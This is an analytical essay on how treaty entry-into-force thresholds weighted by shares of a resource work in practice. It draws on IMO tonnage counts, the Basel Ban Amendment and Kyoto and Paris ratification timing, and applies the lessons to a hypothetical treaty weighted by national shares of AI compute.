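GATT's members needed an amending protocol to replace an old table of trade shares. Many shipping treaties have no such table. Their depositary, the United Nations' International Maritime Organization (IMO), uses recent figures to calculate the ratifying states' share of the world merchant fleet.

### Where the tonnage figures come from

Ships take in seawater for stability and release it in other ports, along with whatever lives in it. The Ballast Water Management Convention of 2004 requires them to manage this water so that they do not spread invasive species. ABS (2015), a society that inspects and certifies ships, quotes Article 18, under which the convention enters into force twelve months after at least 30 states have ratified it, provided that their combined fleets make up at least 35% of the gross tonnage of the world's merchant shipping.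 Gross tonnage (GT) measures a ship's internal volume. The article does not specify a year or a source for the tonnage figures.

In practice IMO gets its tonnage figures from a company, IHS Maritime & Trade. According to IMO (2015), the company normally delivers two sets a year. IMO uses the figures for fleets on 31 December for treaties, and those for 30 June to calculate what each member state pays towards IMO's budget. States have until 31 October to confirm their tonnage for the June set, but the deadlines are so tight that some figures go to IMO unverified.

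IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry into force conditions* (2014) explains that the December figures used to come out the following April and then applied for about a year. A "current" share could therefore be up to sixteen months old. At least one shipping treaty uses data from states rather than from a company. Finland submitted its own cargo figures for 2025 when it acceded to the protocol on hazardous cargo in June 2026, according to IMO's *Accession by Finland* (2026).

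### The ballast water count

In November 2015, Morocco, Indonesia and Ghana ratified the ballast water convention, bringing the number of ratifying states to 47. When Indonesia deposited its instrument on 24 November, IMO's Secretary-General announced that the states might have reached the threshold. The coverage ABS found on IMO's website, based on figures for the end of 2014, was 34.07%, which was below the threshold. Those figures were almost a year old and the gap was small, so IMO asked IHS to check the fleets again.

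On 16 December IMO gave its members the June figures, which it had compiled for their budget contributions. These put the 47 states just above 35%, but some of the data were unverified, and IMO knew that some states had gained ships since June and others had lost them. Koji Sekimizu, then Secretary-General, asked for full verification of the fleets as they stood when the three states made their deposits.

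In January 2016, before verification was finished, IMO's *Insufficient tonnage to trigger entry into force despite recent ratifications* (2016) announced that the 47 states had "at most" 34.56%. The final result was 34.35%, according to ECO Magazine's *IMO: Verification of Tonnage Figures for BWM Convention Completed*. This figure was based on fleets as of 31 December 2015, more than a month after the deposits. Maritime Cyprus' *Ballast Water Convention to enter into force in 2017* (2016) attributes the mistaken belief that the threshold had been met to Indonesia's fleet, which turned out to be smaller than documented.

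| Announcement | Ratifying states | Coverage | Fleet figures used |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 47 | 34.07% | End of 2014 |
| December 2015 | 47 | Possibly just over 35% | June 2015, partly unverified |
| January 2016 | 47 | At most 34.56% | Verification under way |
| February 2016 | 47 | 34.35% | 31 December 2015 |
| 7 March 2016 | 48 | 34.82% | End of February 2016 |
| 10 June 2016 | 51 | 34.87% | Not stated |
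| 8 September 2016 | 52 | 35.14% | Not stated |

The first four rows describe the same 47 states. Their coverage varied by about a percentage point depending on the date of the figures and how carefully they had been checked, and the threshold lay within that range. This happened with a resource that changes slowly (the world fleet grew by about 3% in 2016).

Belgium ratified next, on 7 March 2016, and IMO (2016) put coverage at 34.82%. Shortly before, Mouawad (2016), in *Ballast Water Management*, had predicted 34.95%. He estimated Belgium's share at about 0.6%, up from 0.43% at the end of 2014, because large new tankers had since joined its register. Coverage actually rose by 0.47 points.

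Fiji and Saint Lucia followed, but coverage fell to 34.81% because the fleets of the ratifying states grew more slowly than the rest of the world's. Seatrade Maritime reported that Peru's deposit on 10 June added 0.06 percentage points, and IMO announced a new total of 34.87%.

Attention then turned to Finland, whose ships made up 0.14% of world tonnage according to Splash247's *Finland signs Ballast Water Management Convention, will enter into force in 2017* (2016). In March, Lloyd's Register had calculated that Finland would leave the total 0.04 percentage points short of the threshold (Recycling Ships, *Ballast Water Management Convention edges closer*, 2016). Even Finland's transport ministry did not claim to know whether the states had reached the threshold, and its press release, quoted by PortNews (2016), left that calculation to IMO in September.

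Finland deposited its instrument on 8 September, and IMO (2016) announced coverage of 35.1441% and entry into force one year later. Finland's ships account for about half of the rise since June. The rest, roughly 0.13 points, came from changes in the fleets and matched the gap that Finland had to close. If Finland's share was 0.14%, the other 51 states held almost exactly 35.00%, and they may have crossed the threshold before Finland deposited, without any new ratification. The published figures are too coarse to show whether they did.

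### What the doubt cost

Shipowners needed to know the date because it determined when they had to install expensive treatment equipment. IMO's assembly had recommended a schedule in which new ships would comply on delivery and existing ships at their first renewal survey after entry into force. These surveys normally take place every five years. If the ratifications of November 2015 had been enough, the convention would have entered into force on 24 November 2016, and a ship with a survey due that December would have needed the equipment by then. Under the same schedule, entry into force in September 2017 let its owner wait until about 2021. *Technical Circular No.07* (2016), from the Indian ship-certification society IRClass, invited owners who might be able to change their ships' compliance dates to contact the society.

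The schedule was also in doubt. The convention's original text set different dates, some already past, and IMO's members could amend it only once it was in force. ABS warned that if the count confirmed that the threshold had been met, the members would have to prepare amendments quickly, in April 2016. If it did not, each ratifying state might have to decide which schedule to apply.

A late count would also have shortened owners' notice. IMO intended to count the twelve months from Indonesia's deposit, even though verification was still under way, so owners would have learned in February 2016 that almost three months had already passed.

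Some of this uncertainty comes with any trigger, since nobody can know when the next government will ratify. In March 2016 the UK Chamber of Shipping expected states to close the gap within one or two months, bringing "a tsunami of compliance costs and uncertainties", according to Maritime Professional's *BWM Convention* (2016). Closing the gap took six months. Current shares added doubt about whether the threshold had already been met and whether a particular ratification would be enough. Kyoto's fixed shares had left no such doubt about the effect of Russia's ratification.

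IMO dealt with part of the problem by recalculating the shares every month, as Seatrade Maritime's *Ballast water convention poised for adoption…again* (2016) reported, and it could announce the result of Finland's deposit the same day. Frequent, verified figures shorten the period of uncertainty but do not remove it for a state that has to decide months ahead. Recalculation did keep the convention's weights close to current during the twelve years between its adoption and the meeting of the threshold, whereas a table fixed in 2004 would have missed every later change of flag.

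### The highest year in ten

The Hong Kong Convention of 2009, which regulates how old ships are broken up, combines current fleet figures with a record of the past. Article 17 requires ratification by at least 15 states whose fleets make up at least 40% of world tonnage. It also requires these states to have enough capacity to recycle ships:

V / F ≥ 3%

F is the gross tonnage of the ratifying states' fleets. V is those states' "combined maximum annual ship recycling volume" during the preceding ten years. IMO's *Calculation of Recycling Capacity for Meeting the Entry-into-Force Conditions* (2009) calculates V by adding together each state's highest annual volume, even if the peaks fall in different years.

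It makes sense to use more than one year because recycling rises and falls with the shipping market and the price of steel, as Mikelis (2019) explains in *Ship Recycling*. A yard that was half empty last year may still have the capacity it had in a busy year. But a peak year can also overstate a country's current capacity. China recycled 8.2 million GT in 2012 and banned imports of ships for recycling from the end of 2018. If it had ratified in 2020, the rule would still have credited it with its 2012 volume. China did not ratify, and TradeWinds' *Beijing poses capacity conundrum for Hong Kong Convention* reports Mikelis's warning that its exit from recycling foreign ships could make the condition harder to meet.

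The amount of recycling required also changes, because F is in the denominator. If the ratifiers have exactly 40% of the world fleet, V must be at least 1.2% of the world fleet. That minimum rose from 12.5 million GT in 2011 to 17.2 million in 2020, according to IMO's *Calculation of recycling capacity for meeting the entry-into-force conditions* (2021). India and Turkey's peak recycling volumes, which totaled 13.75 million GT, would have met the minimum in 2014 but not in 2020.

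Ratification by a state with a large fleet could even push the group below the 3% threshold. In September 2021, the 17 ratifying states had a recycling volume (V) of 13.95 million GT, which was 3.3% of their combined fleet (F), but that fleet made up only 29.8% of world tonnage. If countries with many ships and no recycling yards had joined and raised that share to 40%, V would have fallen to 2.4% of F.

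Bangladesh and Liberia both deposited their instruments on 26 June 2023. Liberia has one of the world's largest fleets but recycles hardly any ships, while Bangladesh has a small fleet and one of the largest ship recycling industries. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023) lists the resulting totals as 22 states, 45.81% of world tonnage and a recycling volume (V) of 23,848,453 GT, or 3.31% of those states' combined fleet. These figures imply a combined fleet of about 720 million GT and a minimum V of about 21.6 million GT.

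Whether V was high enough probably depended on India's busiest year. IMO's *Condition for Entry into Force of the Hong Kong Convention* lists India's volume as 8.5 million GT in 2011, 12.2 million in 2012 and 8.1 million in 2013, so the 2012 figure was the one counted for India as long as that year stayed in the window. For 2016, NGO Shipbreaking Platform's *Worldwide overview* (2017) gives a world total of 27.4 million GT, of which India recycled 30%, or about 8.2 million. India's volume in 2017 was lower still. The table compares the June 2023 count with what it would have been without 2012.

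| | With India's 2012 volume | With India's 2016 volume |
|---|---|---|
| India (million GT) | 12.21 | 8.22 |
| Other 21 ratifiers (million GT) | 11.64 | 11.64 |
| Total, V (million GT) | 23.85 | 19.86 |
| V as a share of F | 3.31% | 2.8% |

IMO did not state in its announcement which ten years it used. But the total is so high that it almost certainly includes India's 2012 peak, so the window probably ran from 2012 to 2021. IMO's statistics for a calendar year usually came out the following April or May. If IMO had used the 2022 figures in June 2023, 2012 would have left the window, and the states would probably have missed the 3% minimum without any change in their fleets or yards.

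A country's weight can also rise when a new peak enters the window. Bangladesh's highest year was 2012, with 8.8 million GT, until it recycled about 9.6 million in 2016 on the NGO's figures. That raised its weight by 0.8 million GT for the following decade. For a resource that grows every year, as compute has, the same rule would nearly always pick the latest year. It would give a different result from using the latest year only for a country that had lost capacity.

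### When the text names no date

Governments argued for years over a similar omission in the Basel Convention, the treaty on international movements of hazardous waste, which did not say when to count its parties. In September 1995 the parties adopted the Ban Amendment, to stop a group consisting mainly of OECD and EU countries from exporting such waste to other countries. Article 17(5) required acceptance by three-fourths of the parties "who accepted them", meaning the amendments. The parties disagreed over whether this meant three-fourths of the parties in 1995 or of the parties on the day the depositary counted. The rule counts every party equally rather than weighting them by a resource, but a clause that requires a share of world compute without giving a date would raise the same question.

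In March 2004 the UN's Office of Legal Affairs, which acts for the Secretary-General as depositary, replied to a question from the Basel Convention secretariat. It said that where a treaty is silent or ambiguous, the Secretary-General counts the parties at the time of each deposit, which it called the "current time approach". A depositary can count the parties as of adoption, the "fixed time approach", only if the treaty specifies it.

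The current-time reading nearly doubled the number of acceptances the amendment needed. The convention had 159 parties in 2004, so the amendment needed 120 acceptances, and the office noted that this number would have to be recalculated whenever another state joined. *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*, a running count by the campaign group Basel Action Network, lists 87 parties in September 1995, which would require 66 acceptances. Under the current-time reading, every four states that joined raised the requirement by three, whether or not they had any interest in the ban. Under the fixed-time reading, states that joined after 1995 could accept the amendment, but their acceptances would not count toward bringing it into force.

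Supporters of the ban wanted the lower number. In a speech to the parties' ninth conference, *Intervention BAN Amendment*, a campaigner argued that everyone had assumed a fixed count for years and that the parties, as "masters of the Convention", could choose their interpretation. The UN lawyers had already accepted the second point in a 2007 letter, where they described the depositary's practice as a fallback that applies unless the parties formally agree on another reading.

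In Decision BC-10/3 of 2011, quoted by the Basel Convention secretariat, the parties chose the fixed-time reading for amendments under Article 17(5). Collecting enough acceptances still took eight more years. The amendment entered into force on 5 December 2019, more than 24 years after its adoption, and binds only the parties that accepted it, according to the Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment*.

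The UN advice concerned amendments and numbers of parties, so it does not strictly settle how to measure tonnage or compute. But IMO's practice is consistent with it, because the ballast water clause gives no date and IMO counts current fleets. Drafters who want fixed shares should therefore write the date into the treaty. The Basel parties could correct the omission later because their convention was already in force and had a conference that could adopt an interpretation. A new compute treaty would not have such a conference.

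### Whether a crossing can be undone

The wording of the shipping treaties suggests that a treaty still enters into force if current shares fall back below the threshold during the waiting period. The ballast water convention enters into force twelve months after "the date on which" enough states have deposited, and Article 18 does not require them still to hold 35% at the end of that period. Article 17 of the Hong Kong Convention, reproduced by the NUS Centre for International Law, makes separate provision for states that ratify after the requirements "have been met" but before entry into force. Under both texts, the threshold is met on a particular date. IMO reads them the same way, and its later paper on the Hong Kong Convention records that the conditions "were met on 26 June 2023 and, therefore," the convention will enter into force.

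The ballast water convention never tested this reading. Coverage was only 0.14 percentage points above the threshold in September 2016, but Panama, which had one of the world's largest fleets, joined the next month and raised it to 53.28%, according to PortNews' *Panama accedes to global treaty to halt invasive aquatic species* (2016). The convention entered into force on 8 September 2017 (Verdragenbank, *International Convention for the control and management of ships' ballast water*).

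The Hong Kong Convention probably tested it, although nobody seems to have raised the issue. When the convention entered into force on 26 June 2025, it had 24 parties with 57.15% of world tonnage, according to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* (2025). The two additions since 2023 were the Marshall Islands, which has a very large fleet, and Pakistan, which recycles many ships. Even if the world fleet had not grown since June 2023, the parties' fleets would have totalled about 900 million GT, and 3% of that is 27 million. India's 2012 peak had left the window by then. Using the 2016 volumes for India and Pakistan and the 2023 total for everyone else, V is about 25.9 million GT, or 2.9%. This estimate combines two different sets of statistics, and it would be too low if India or Pakistan had a busier year after 2017. If it is right, the convention entered into force even though its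 parties no longer met the recycling condition.

No court has ruled on the point, and a treaty could provide otherwise. The OECD's tax convention does so after it enters into force, when withdrawals can end it. A compute treaty that required the ratifiers to keep their share through the waiting period would need an explicit clause saying so, with a date for the second count.

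## What compute growth does to fixed and current shares

The world's merchant fleet grew by about 3% in 2016, and even at that pace IMO struggled to tell when the ballast water convention had met its threshold. AI compute is growing far faster. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A figure for a country's compute is therefore soon out of date, but its share of the world total may still be right. Fixed and current shares give different results only when some countries' compute grows faster than others'.

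### Old amounts in a growing total

Emberson writes for Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates chip sales from company reports and analysts' figures. If the world's stock of compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the compute in a snapshot equals 30% of the stock after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. Growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold in the latest year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, and at that rate the snapshot equals 38%, 15% and 6% of the stock. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

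The size of the stock is less certain than its growth. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (January 2026) puts it at 15 million, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) at 17.1 million, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) at roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Sold chips take time to install, so fewer were running by then. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million were running, and if it takes two, about 12 million were.

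Rapid growth of the total would quickly undermine a trigger that set an amount instead of a share. Suppose a treaty required its ratifiers to hold 10 million H100-equivalents, which was half of everything sold by the end of 2025. After two more years of 2.6-fold annual growth, that amount would be 7% of the total, and a few countries with a small part of the world's compute could bring the treaty into force.

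Using figures from different years, as the Paris Agreement's table did, would also distort shares. Suppose two countries have equal compute, and each country's compute grows 2.6-fold a year. If the first country's figure is current and the second's is two years old, the second country appears to have 13% of their combined compute instead of 50%. The common date for a snapshot should be exact to the month, since at this rate the stock grows by about 8% every month.

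### Coverage when two groups grow at different rates

In the coverage formula, let R and N be the ratifiers' and the other states' amounts at signature. If the ratifiers' compute grows by a factor a each year and the others' by a factor b, coverage after t years is

C(t) = R·a^t / (R·a^t + N·b^t)

Dividing the top and bottom by b^t leaves only the ratio a/b. Coverage therefore changes just as much when the groups grow 3.3-fold and 3-fold as when one grows by 10% and the other stays still. Each year, the ratio of the ratifiers' compute to everyone else's is multiplied by a/b. The time until coverage reaches a threshold T is then

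t = ln[(T / (1 − T)) · (N / R)] / ln(a/b)

Suppose the threshold is 55% and the non-ratifiers' yearly growth factor is 1.35 times the ratifiers', for example 2.7 against 2. Ratifiers that start with 60% of compute fall to the threshold after eight months, while ratifiers that start with 70% take a little over two years.

If a group holds a share C of total compute, its coverage changes at a rate of C(1 − C)·ln(a/b), where a and b are the annual growth factors for the group and for everyone else. The rate is greatest when C is one half. With the same growth gap, a group near 50% gains or loses about 7.5 percentage points a year, while a group near 5% gains or loses about 1.4. Uneven growth therefore has close to its largest effect near thresholds such as Kyoto's 55%.

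The growth factor b must be the growth of the other states' compute, not of the world total. In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading AI developers hold 20% of world compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so they reach about 80% within five years. But the world total includes those two companies, so everyone else's compute must grow more and more slowly for the total to only triple each year. If everyone else's compute triples every year instead, the two companies hold 51% after five years.

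### Four states over three years

In this invented example, four states, A to D, sign a treaty with a threshold of 55%. Their compute stocks add up to 100 at signature, so each state's stock equals its percentage share. A and B double their compute every year, C triples it and D quadruples it.

| | At signature | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 50 (50%) | 100 (41.7%) | 200 (32.3%) | 400 (23.0%) |
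| State B | 20 (20%) | 40 (16.7%) | 80 (12.9%) | 160 (9.2%) |
| State C | 20 (20%) | 60 (25.0%) | 180 (29.0%) | 540 (31.0%) |
| State D | 10 (10%) | 40 (16.7%) | 160 (25.8%) | 640 (36.8%) |
| A and B together | 70% | 58.3% | 45.2% | 32.2% |
| C and D together | 30% | 41.7% | 54.8% | 67.8% |

If A and B deposit after two years, fixed shares give them coverage of 70% and the treaty starts. They hold only 45.2% of current compute, so the trigger has failed to protect the early ratifiers from a false start, in which the treaty binds them while more than half of compute is outside it.

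If C and D deposit after three years instead, they cannot start the treaty because their fixed shares total only 30%, although they hold 67.8% of current compute. This false block leaves the states with most of the compute free to continue. They can bind themselves under this treaty only if A joins, because B's 20% would bring them to just 50%.

A is also the only state whose snapshot share exceeds 45%, so fixed shares give it a permanent veto. With current shares it loses the veto within eight months. After three years it holds 23% of the compute, less than either C or D, but with fixed shares the other three still cannot proceed without it.

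Using current shares prevents both errors on the day of the test, but it does not keep coverage from falling afterwards. If A and B deposit after one year, they have 58.3% and the treaty can start under either rule. About three months later, their coverage falls below 55%. If crossing the threshold is final, the treaty continues to bind A and B as their share of compute shrinks to a minority, just as it would after a false start. To keep coverage up, they need C or D to join, which a trigger cannot make happen.

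The formula needs care when a group's members grow at different rates, as C and D do. Their combined stock grows 3.33-fold in the first year, 3.4-fold in the second and 3.47-fold in the third, because D makes up a growing share of it. Using the first year's growth factor for every year would understate how fast the group's coverage rises.

In the example, shares drift by 11.7 percentage points in the first year and 37.8 points over three years, compared with 9.8 points in fourteen years for Kyoto. Real national shares would have to change very unevenly to match the example.

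### Five figures for China's share

Shares from two dates are comparable only if both figures count the same thing. Most estimates of computing power use H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so one of Google's newest chips in the data counts as about 2.3 H100s. Measuring in gigawatts of electric power instead changes the shares, because some countries' chips need more power for the same work.

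Estimates of China's share differ in what they count and how they assign it to a country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a newer database that uses customs records to trace where chips ended up, and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, gives more detail from that database. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, uses Epoch's ownership data but measures power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) adds up the performance of individual AI supercomputers by location, using data from 2019 to 2025.

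| What the figure counts | China's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| Computing power delivered to China since 2022, including Chinese chips | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| Gigawatts of AI compute, 2026 | 11.5% | Europe 2031 |
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, early 2025 | 15% | Pilz and colleagues |
| Number of AI chips delivered from 2022 to June 2026 | 18% | Banyan Hill |

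China's 5% share in the first row and its 11.5% share in the third rest on the same ownership data. They differ because Chinese chips use more power for the same computing, so treating them as old and new shares would wrongly suggest that China's share had more than doubled. Epoch AI says that the share owned by Chinese companies has fallen over time.

The same mistake is possible with the United States. Its share is about 75% of the performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset and 72% of the computing power delivered since 2022 in the customs data. The American share rose within the customs data, but putting these two figures in date order would suggest that it fell after early 2025. The datasets also have different gaps. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures in Epoch's data on AI clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure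 is opaque.

A chip can be in one country while its owner is based in another. Nvidia asked the American government for permission to send more than 1.1 million accelerators to companies of ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to iXBT's *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026). The government returned all five applications without reviewing them. If it had approved them, a count by location would have credited the chips to the three host countries, and a count by ownership would have credited most or all of them to China. Liu and Turobov (2026) argue more generally in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor the place where it operates is enough to establish government control.

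Many users rent their compute, which neither method captures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, an estimate meant to include smuggled chips and the foreign compute that China uses remotely. That would be 14% of a world stock of 20 million, almost three times the share that Chinese companies own. ChinaTalk warns that the estimate is reliable only to within an order of magnitude. A treaty that counted rented compute for the user's country would need a rule against counting it again for the country where the chips are.

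Even H100-equivalents may stop being a good unit as chips change. Epoch AI has proposed another measure, an estimate of how many requests a chip can serve at once when AI agents work on long tasks. It depends on memory and the connections between chips as well as chip speed. iXBT reports in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) that the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold by this measure and 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 73% of the total by the new measure and 50% in 8-bit operations. A country that had no Blackwell chips but a typical mix of all the others would therefore have about half as large a share by the new measure as it had in 8-bit operations. If the depositary switched from one unit to the other while states were still ratifying, coverage could jump without anyone installing or retiring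 a chip.

### How far national shares have moved

The customs data come closest to a consistent series for the United States. According to the data, as relayed by Banyan Hill, the country received 60% to 63% of each year's new AI compute from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. Its share of all deliveries since 2022 was therefore between 60% and 63% at the end of 2024, and had risen to 72% by June 2026.

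The American share thus rose by 9 to 12 percentage points in eighteen months, or 6 to 8 points a year. Share drift among all countries was at least that large, since shares also moved between the others. Kyoto's emission shares drifted about a tenth as fast. In terms of the formula, the growth factor of American compute was about 1.3 to 1.4 times that of the rest of the world. In the four-state example, the growth factor of C and D together is about 1.7 times that of A and B, so the example is somewhat more extreme than the recent data.

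A separate series on ownership shows a similar trend. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025, a rise of about 4.6 percentage points a year. This is not a national share, because other American companies also own chips and these five own chips abroad. Epoch starts the comparison in 2024 because its data on Google's own chips begin only in 2023, which makes earlier totals unstable. Adding a chip maker to a database can suddenly raise the measured share of that maker's customers, and a clause on current shares would have to prevent such an addition from counting as growth.

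Measurement error can be as large as a year of drift. Most of the 90% confidence intervals in Epoch's sales data run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to 1.5 times it. A state that holds half of the world's compute would appear to hold 60% if its stock were overestimated by a factor of 1.5. Epoch also counts delivered chips whether or not they are running, and does not subtract retired ones. It expects retirements to matter little while the stock grows so fast, but they would matter more for a country that had stopped buying chips.

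The American share may rise more slowly from now on. With the stock of compute growing 2.6-fold a year, about 62% of it is new at the end of each year, so a country's share of the total soon depends mostly on its share of recent deliveries. If the United States keeps receiving 78% of new compute, its share of the total will rise from 72% to about 76% in the next year and can never rise above 78%. For its share of the total to rise by another 6 to 8 points in a year, its share of new deliveries would have to rise to between about 82% and 85%.

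### Which thresholds the drift would affect

This drift would hardly have affected a threshold of 55%. The United States had more than 55% of delivered compute both at the end of 2024 and in June 2026, so any group that included it would have met the threshold with either set of shares, and all the other countries together would have failed with either. A false start or a false block can occur only if the threshold lies between a group's fixed and current coverage, and no group's coverage crossed 55%.

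Suppose drafters had instead chosen a 70% threshold in early 2025 so that the United States could not meet it alone. With shares fixed at the end of 2024, the country would have needed partners with another 7 to 10 percentage points, but with current shares it would have needed none by June 2026. By the definition above, fixed shares would have caused a false block, but drafters who wanted a second large holder in the treaty would have preferred that result. They could secure it more reliably with a separate condition, such as a minimum number of ratifications or a list of required states.

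At higher thresholds, the choice of unit may matter more than drift in shares. At a 90% threshold, China would have a veto if the treaty measured gigawatts, of which it has 11.5%, but not if the treaty counted the H100-equivalents that Chinese companies own.

Drafters might also require the United States and China to ratify by name and apply the weighted trigger only to everyone else. Those other countries together account for about 18% of delivered compute in the customs data, and a single project can change how they rank. Europe 2031 expects Europe to have about 2 GW of AI compute at the end of 2026, while developers have announced 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates alone. Most of Europe's compute is now in the Nordic countries, but Europe 2031 expects France to have 37% of it by 2031, and Norway and Germany 9% each. Europe 2031 acknowledges that announced data centres may never be built,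 but growth rates as uneven as those of the four invented states are still much more plausible within this group than between the United States and the rest of the world.

The same forecast implies that the large regions' shares will change more slowly than in the recent past. China's share of the world's gigawatts is forecast to rise from around 11% to 15% by 2031, less than a point a year. Europe's share starts and ends near 5% but reaches 8% in 2028, so comparing only the first and last years would miss most of its movement. The United States ends with a little less than 70% and the remaining countries with about 11%.

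Sources disagree on whether China's share of AI compute will rise or fall. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer in its data, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China's share could then fall in H100-equivalents while rising in gigawatts. It also depends heavily on American export policy. iXBT reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the United States approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD accelerators to China, out of more than 3.4 million for which companies had sought licences. None of the approved chips had been shipped by 11 May.

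Epoch's figures imply a world stock of about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. If each accelerator counts as one H100-equivalent, which is about right for the Nvidia model concerned, the approved chips equal about 3% of that stock and all the requested chips about 11%. A change in licensing could therefore shift shares by several percentage points in a few months, which nobody could have predicted from growth trends.

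The risk from a fixed date should shrink if compute growth slows. Europe 2031 estimates that world compute now grows about 2.2-fold a year and forecasts that this will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031. A country that adds no chips keeps 45% of its share after a year of 2.2-fold growth, but 80% after a year of 1.25-fold growth. A two-year delay in ratification could therefore make a 2026 snapshot much less accurate than a 2031 snapshot.

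## How states time their ratifications

Governments can choose when to ratify, and some consider how close the treaty is to its threshold. Under any threshold, a state whose ratification will bring the treaty into force can ask for something in return. If shares are recalculated, timing also matters because a state's weight depends on the date of the count.

### Russia's wait, 2001 to 2004

When the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001, Russia gained a veto over the treaty's entry into force and could ask more of other governments. The rejection also meant that Russia stood to earn less from selling its unused emission allowances. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) cites estimates from 2001 of $4 billion to $35 billion a year from such sales. By 2004, without American demand, an estimate put the income at $150 million to $2 billion.

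In April 2002 the Russian government announced that it would move towards ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, and Prime Minister Mikhail Kasyanov repeated this in September. A year later his deputy, Alexei Gordeyev, said there was "no strict timetable", according to DW's *Russia Wavers on Ratification of Kyoto Protocol* (2003). In December 2003 President Putin's economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, said that Russia could not ratify the Protocol in its present form because it would limit economic growth. *Russia Isn’t Bluffing on Kyoto*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that opposed the Protocol, argued that he was speaking for Putin.

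Russia wanted to join the world trade system, which it had been trying to do since June 1993, more than it wanted anything related to climate. In October 2003 the EU set six conditions for supporting Russia's entry to the WTO, all about its energy market, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*. The EU's main complaint was that cheap gas gave Russian metals and chemicals an unfair advantage. In April 2004 a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2004) openly proposed that Russia ratify Kyoto and raise gas prices in exchange for the EU's agreement to its WTO entry.

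The EU and Russia signed a WTO agreement on 21 May 2004. The EU dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, and Russia pledged to move ahead with Kyoto (AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004)). Russia promised to raise the industrial gas price from $27 per 1,000 cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by 2010. The EU had first wanted it to match the export price of more than $100, according to European Sources Online. Russia also got until 2007 to open its telecoms market and until 2013 to reform the fees it charged foreign airlines to fly over its territory, according to the same source.

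Putin told reporters that the EU had "met us halfway" and that this would help Kyoto (DW's *EU Backs Russian Entry to WTO*). He would not guarantee ratification because the decision was parliament's (Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO backs Kyoto* (2004)), but this caveat meant little because parliament rarely resisted him. Russia deposited its instrument of ratification on 18 November, six months after the agreement with the EU and more than three and a half years after the American rejection.

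It is harder to establish whether Russia delayed in order to bargain. Henry and Sundstrom interviewed fourteen people in Moscow and Washington and conclude that Putin kept his intentions uncertain to win concessions, but that he was also checking the economic arguments and weighing Russia's image abroad. In May 2004 Russia's envoy to the EU said that ratification depended on Russia's interests being met in other areas, such as the WTO. An economist at Environmental Defense, an American campaign group, told Henry and Sundstrom that his organisation had acted as a go-between and suggested to the European Commission that it drop the gas-price demand.

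But neither side formally acknowledged a link, and Putin denied that they had struck a formal bargain. The WTO talks with the EU had already lasted six years, so some of the concessions might have come anyway. Russia also still needed agreements with other WTO members to gain the larger benefit, membership itself. It joined only in August 2012, after what Patrick, in *A Rocky Start to Russian WTO Membership*, calls the longest accession negotiations in the organisation's history.

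Holding out in this way works only if the other states cannot reach the threshold without the holdout and believe it might refuse to ratify. Illarionov's attacks on the Protocol probably made a Russian refusal more believable. Because the shares were fixed, Russia also kept its full weight while it delayed.

### The rush to ratify Paris in 2016

States can also hurry to ratify when shares are fixed. China and the United States deposited their instruments for the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016, just before the G20 summit in Hangzhou, and added 38 percentage points to coverage. India followed on 2 October and brought coverage to about 52%. On 5 October the EU, seven of its member states, Canada and several others deposited their instruments, which raised coverage to almost 59%. The agreement entered into force on 4 November.

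Four days later the United States held a presidential election. Donald Trump had promised in May to cancel American participation, and supporters of the agreement wanted it in force before he could take office. Under Article 28, a party can give notice of withdrawal only three years after the agreement enters into force for it, and the notice takes effect a year later. Because the agreement entered into force in November 2016, the United States could not leave before November 2020.

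The EU had a different deadline, because it wanted to take part as a full member in the parties' first formal meeting in Marrakesh that November. Its ministers agreed on 30 September to ratify without waiting for every member state to finish its own procedure, and the European Parliament consented on 4 October.

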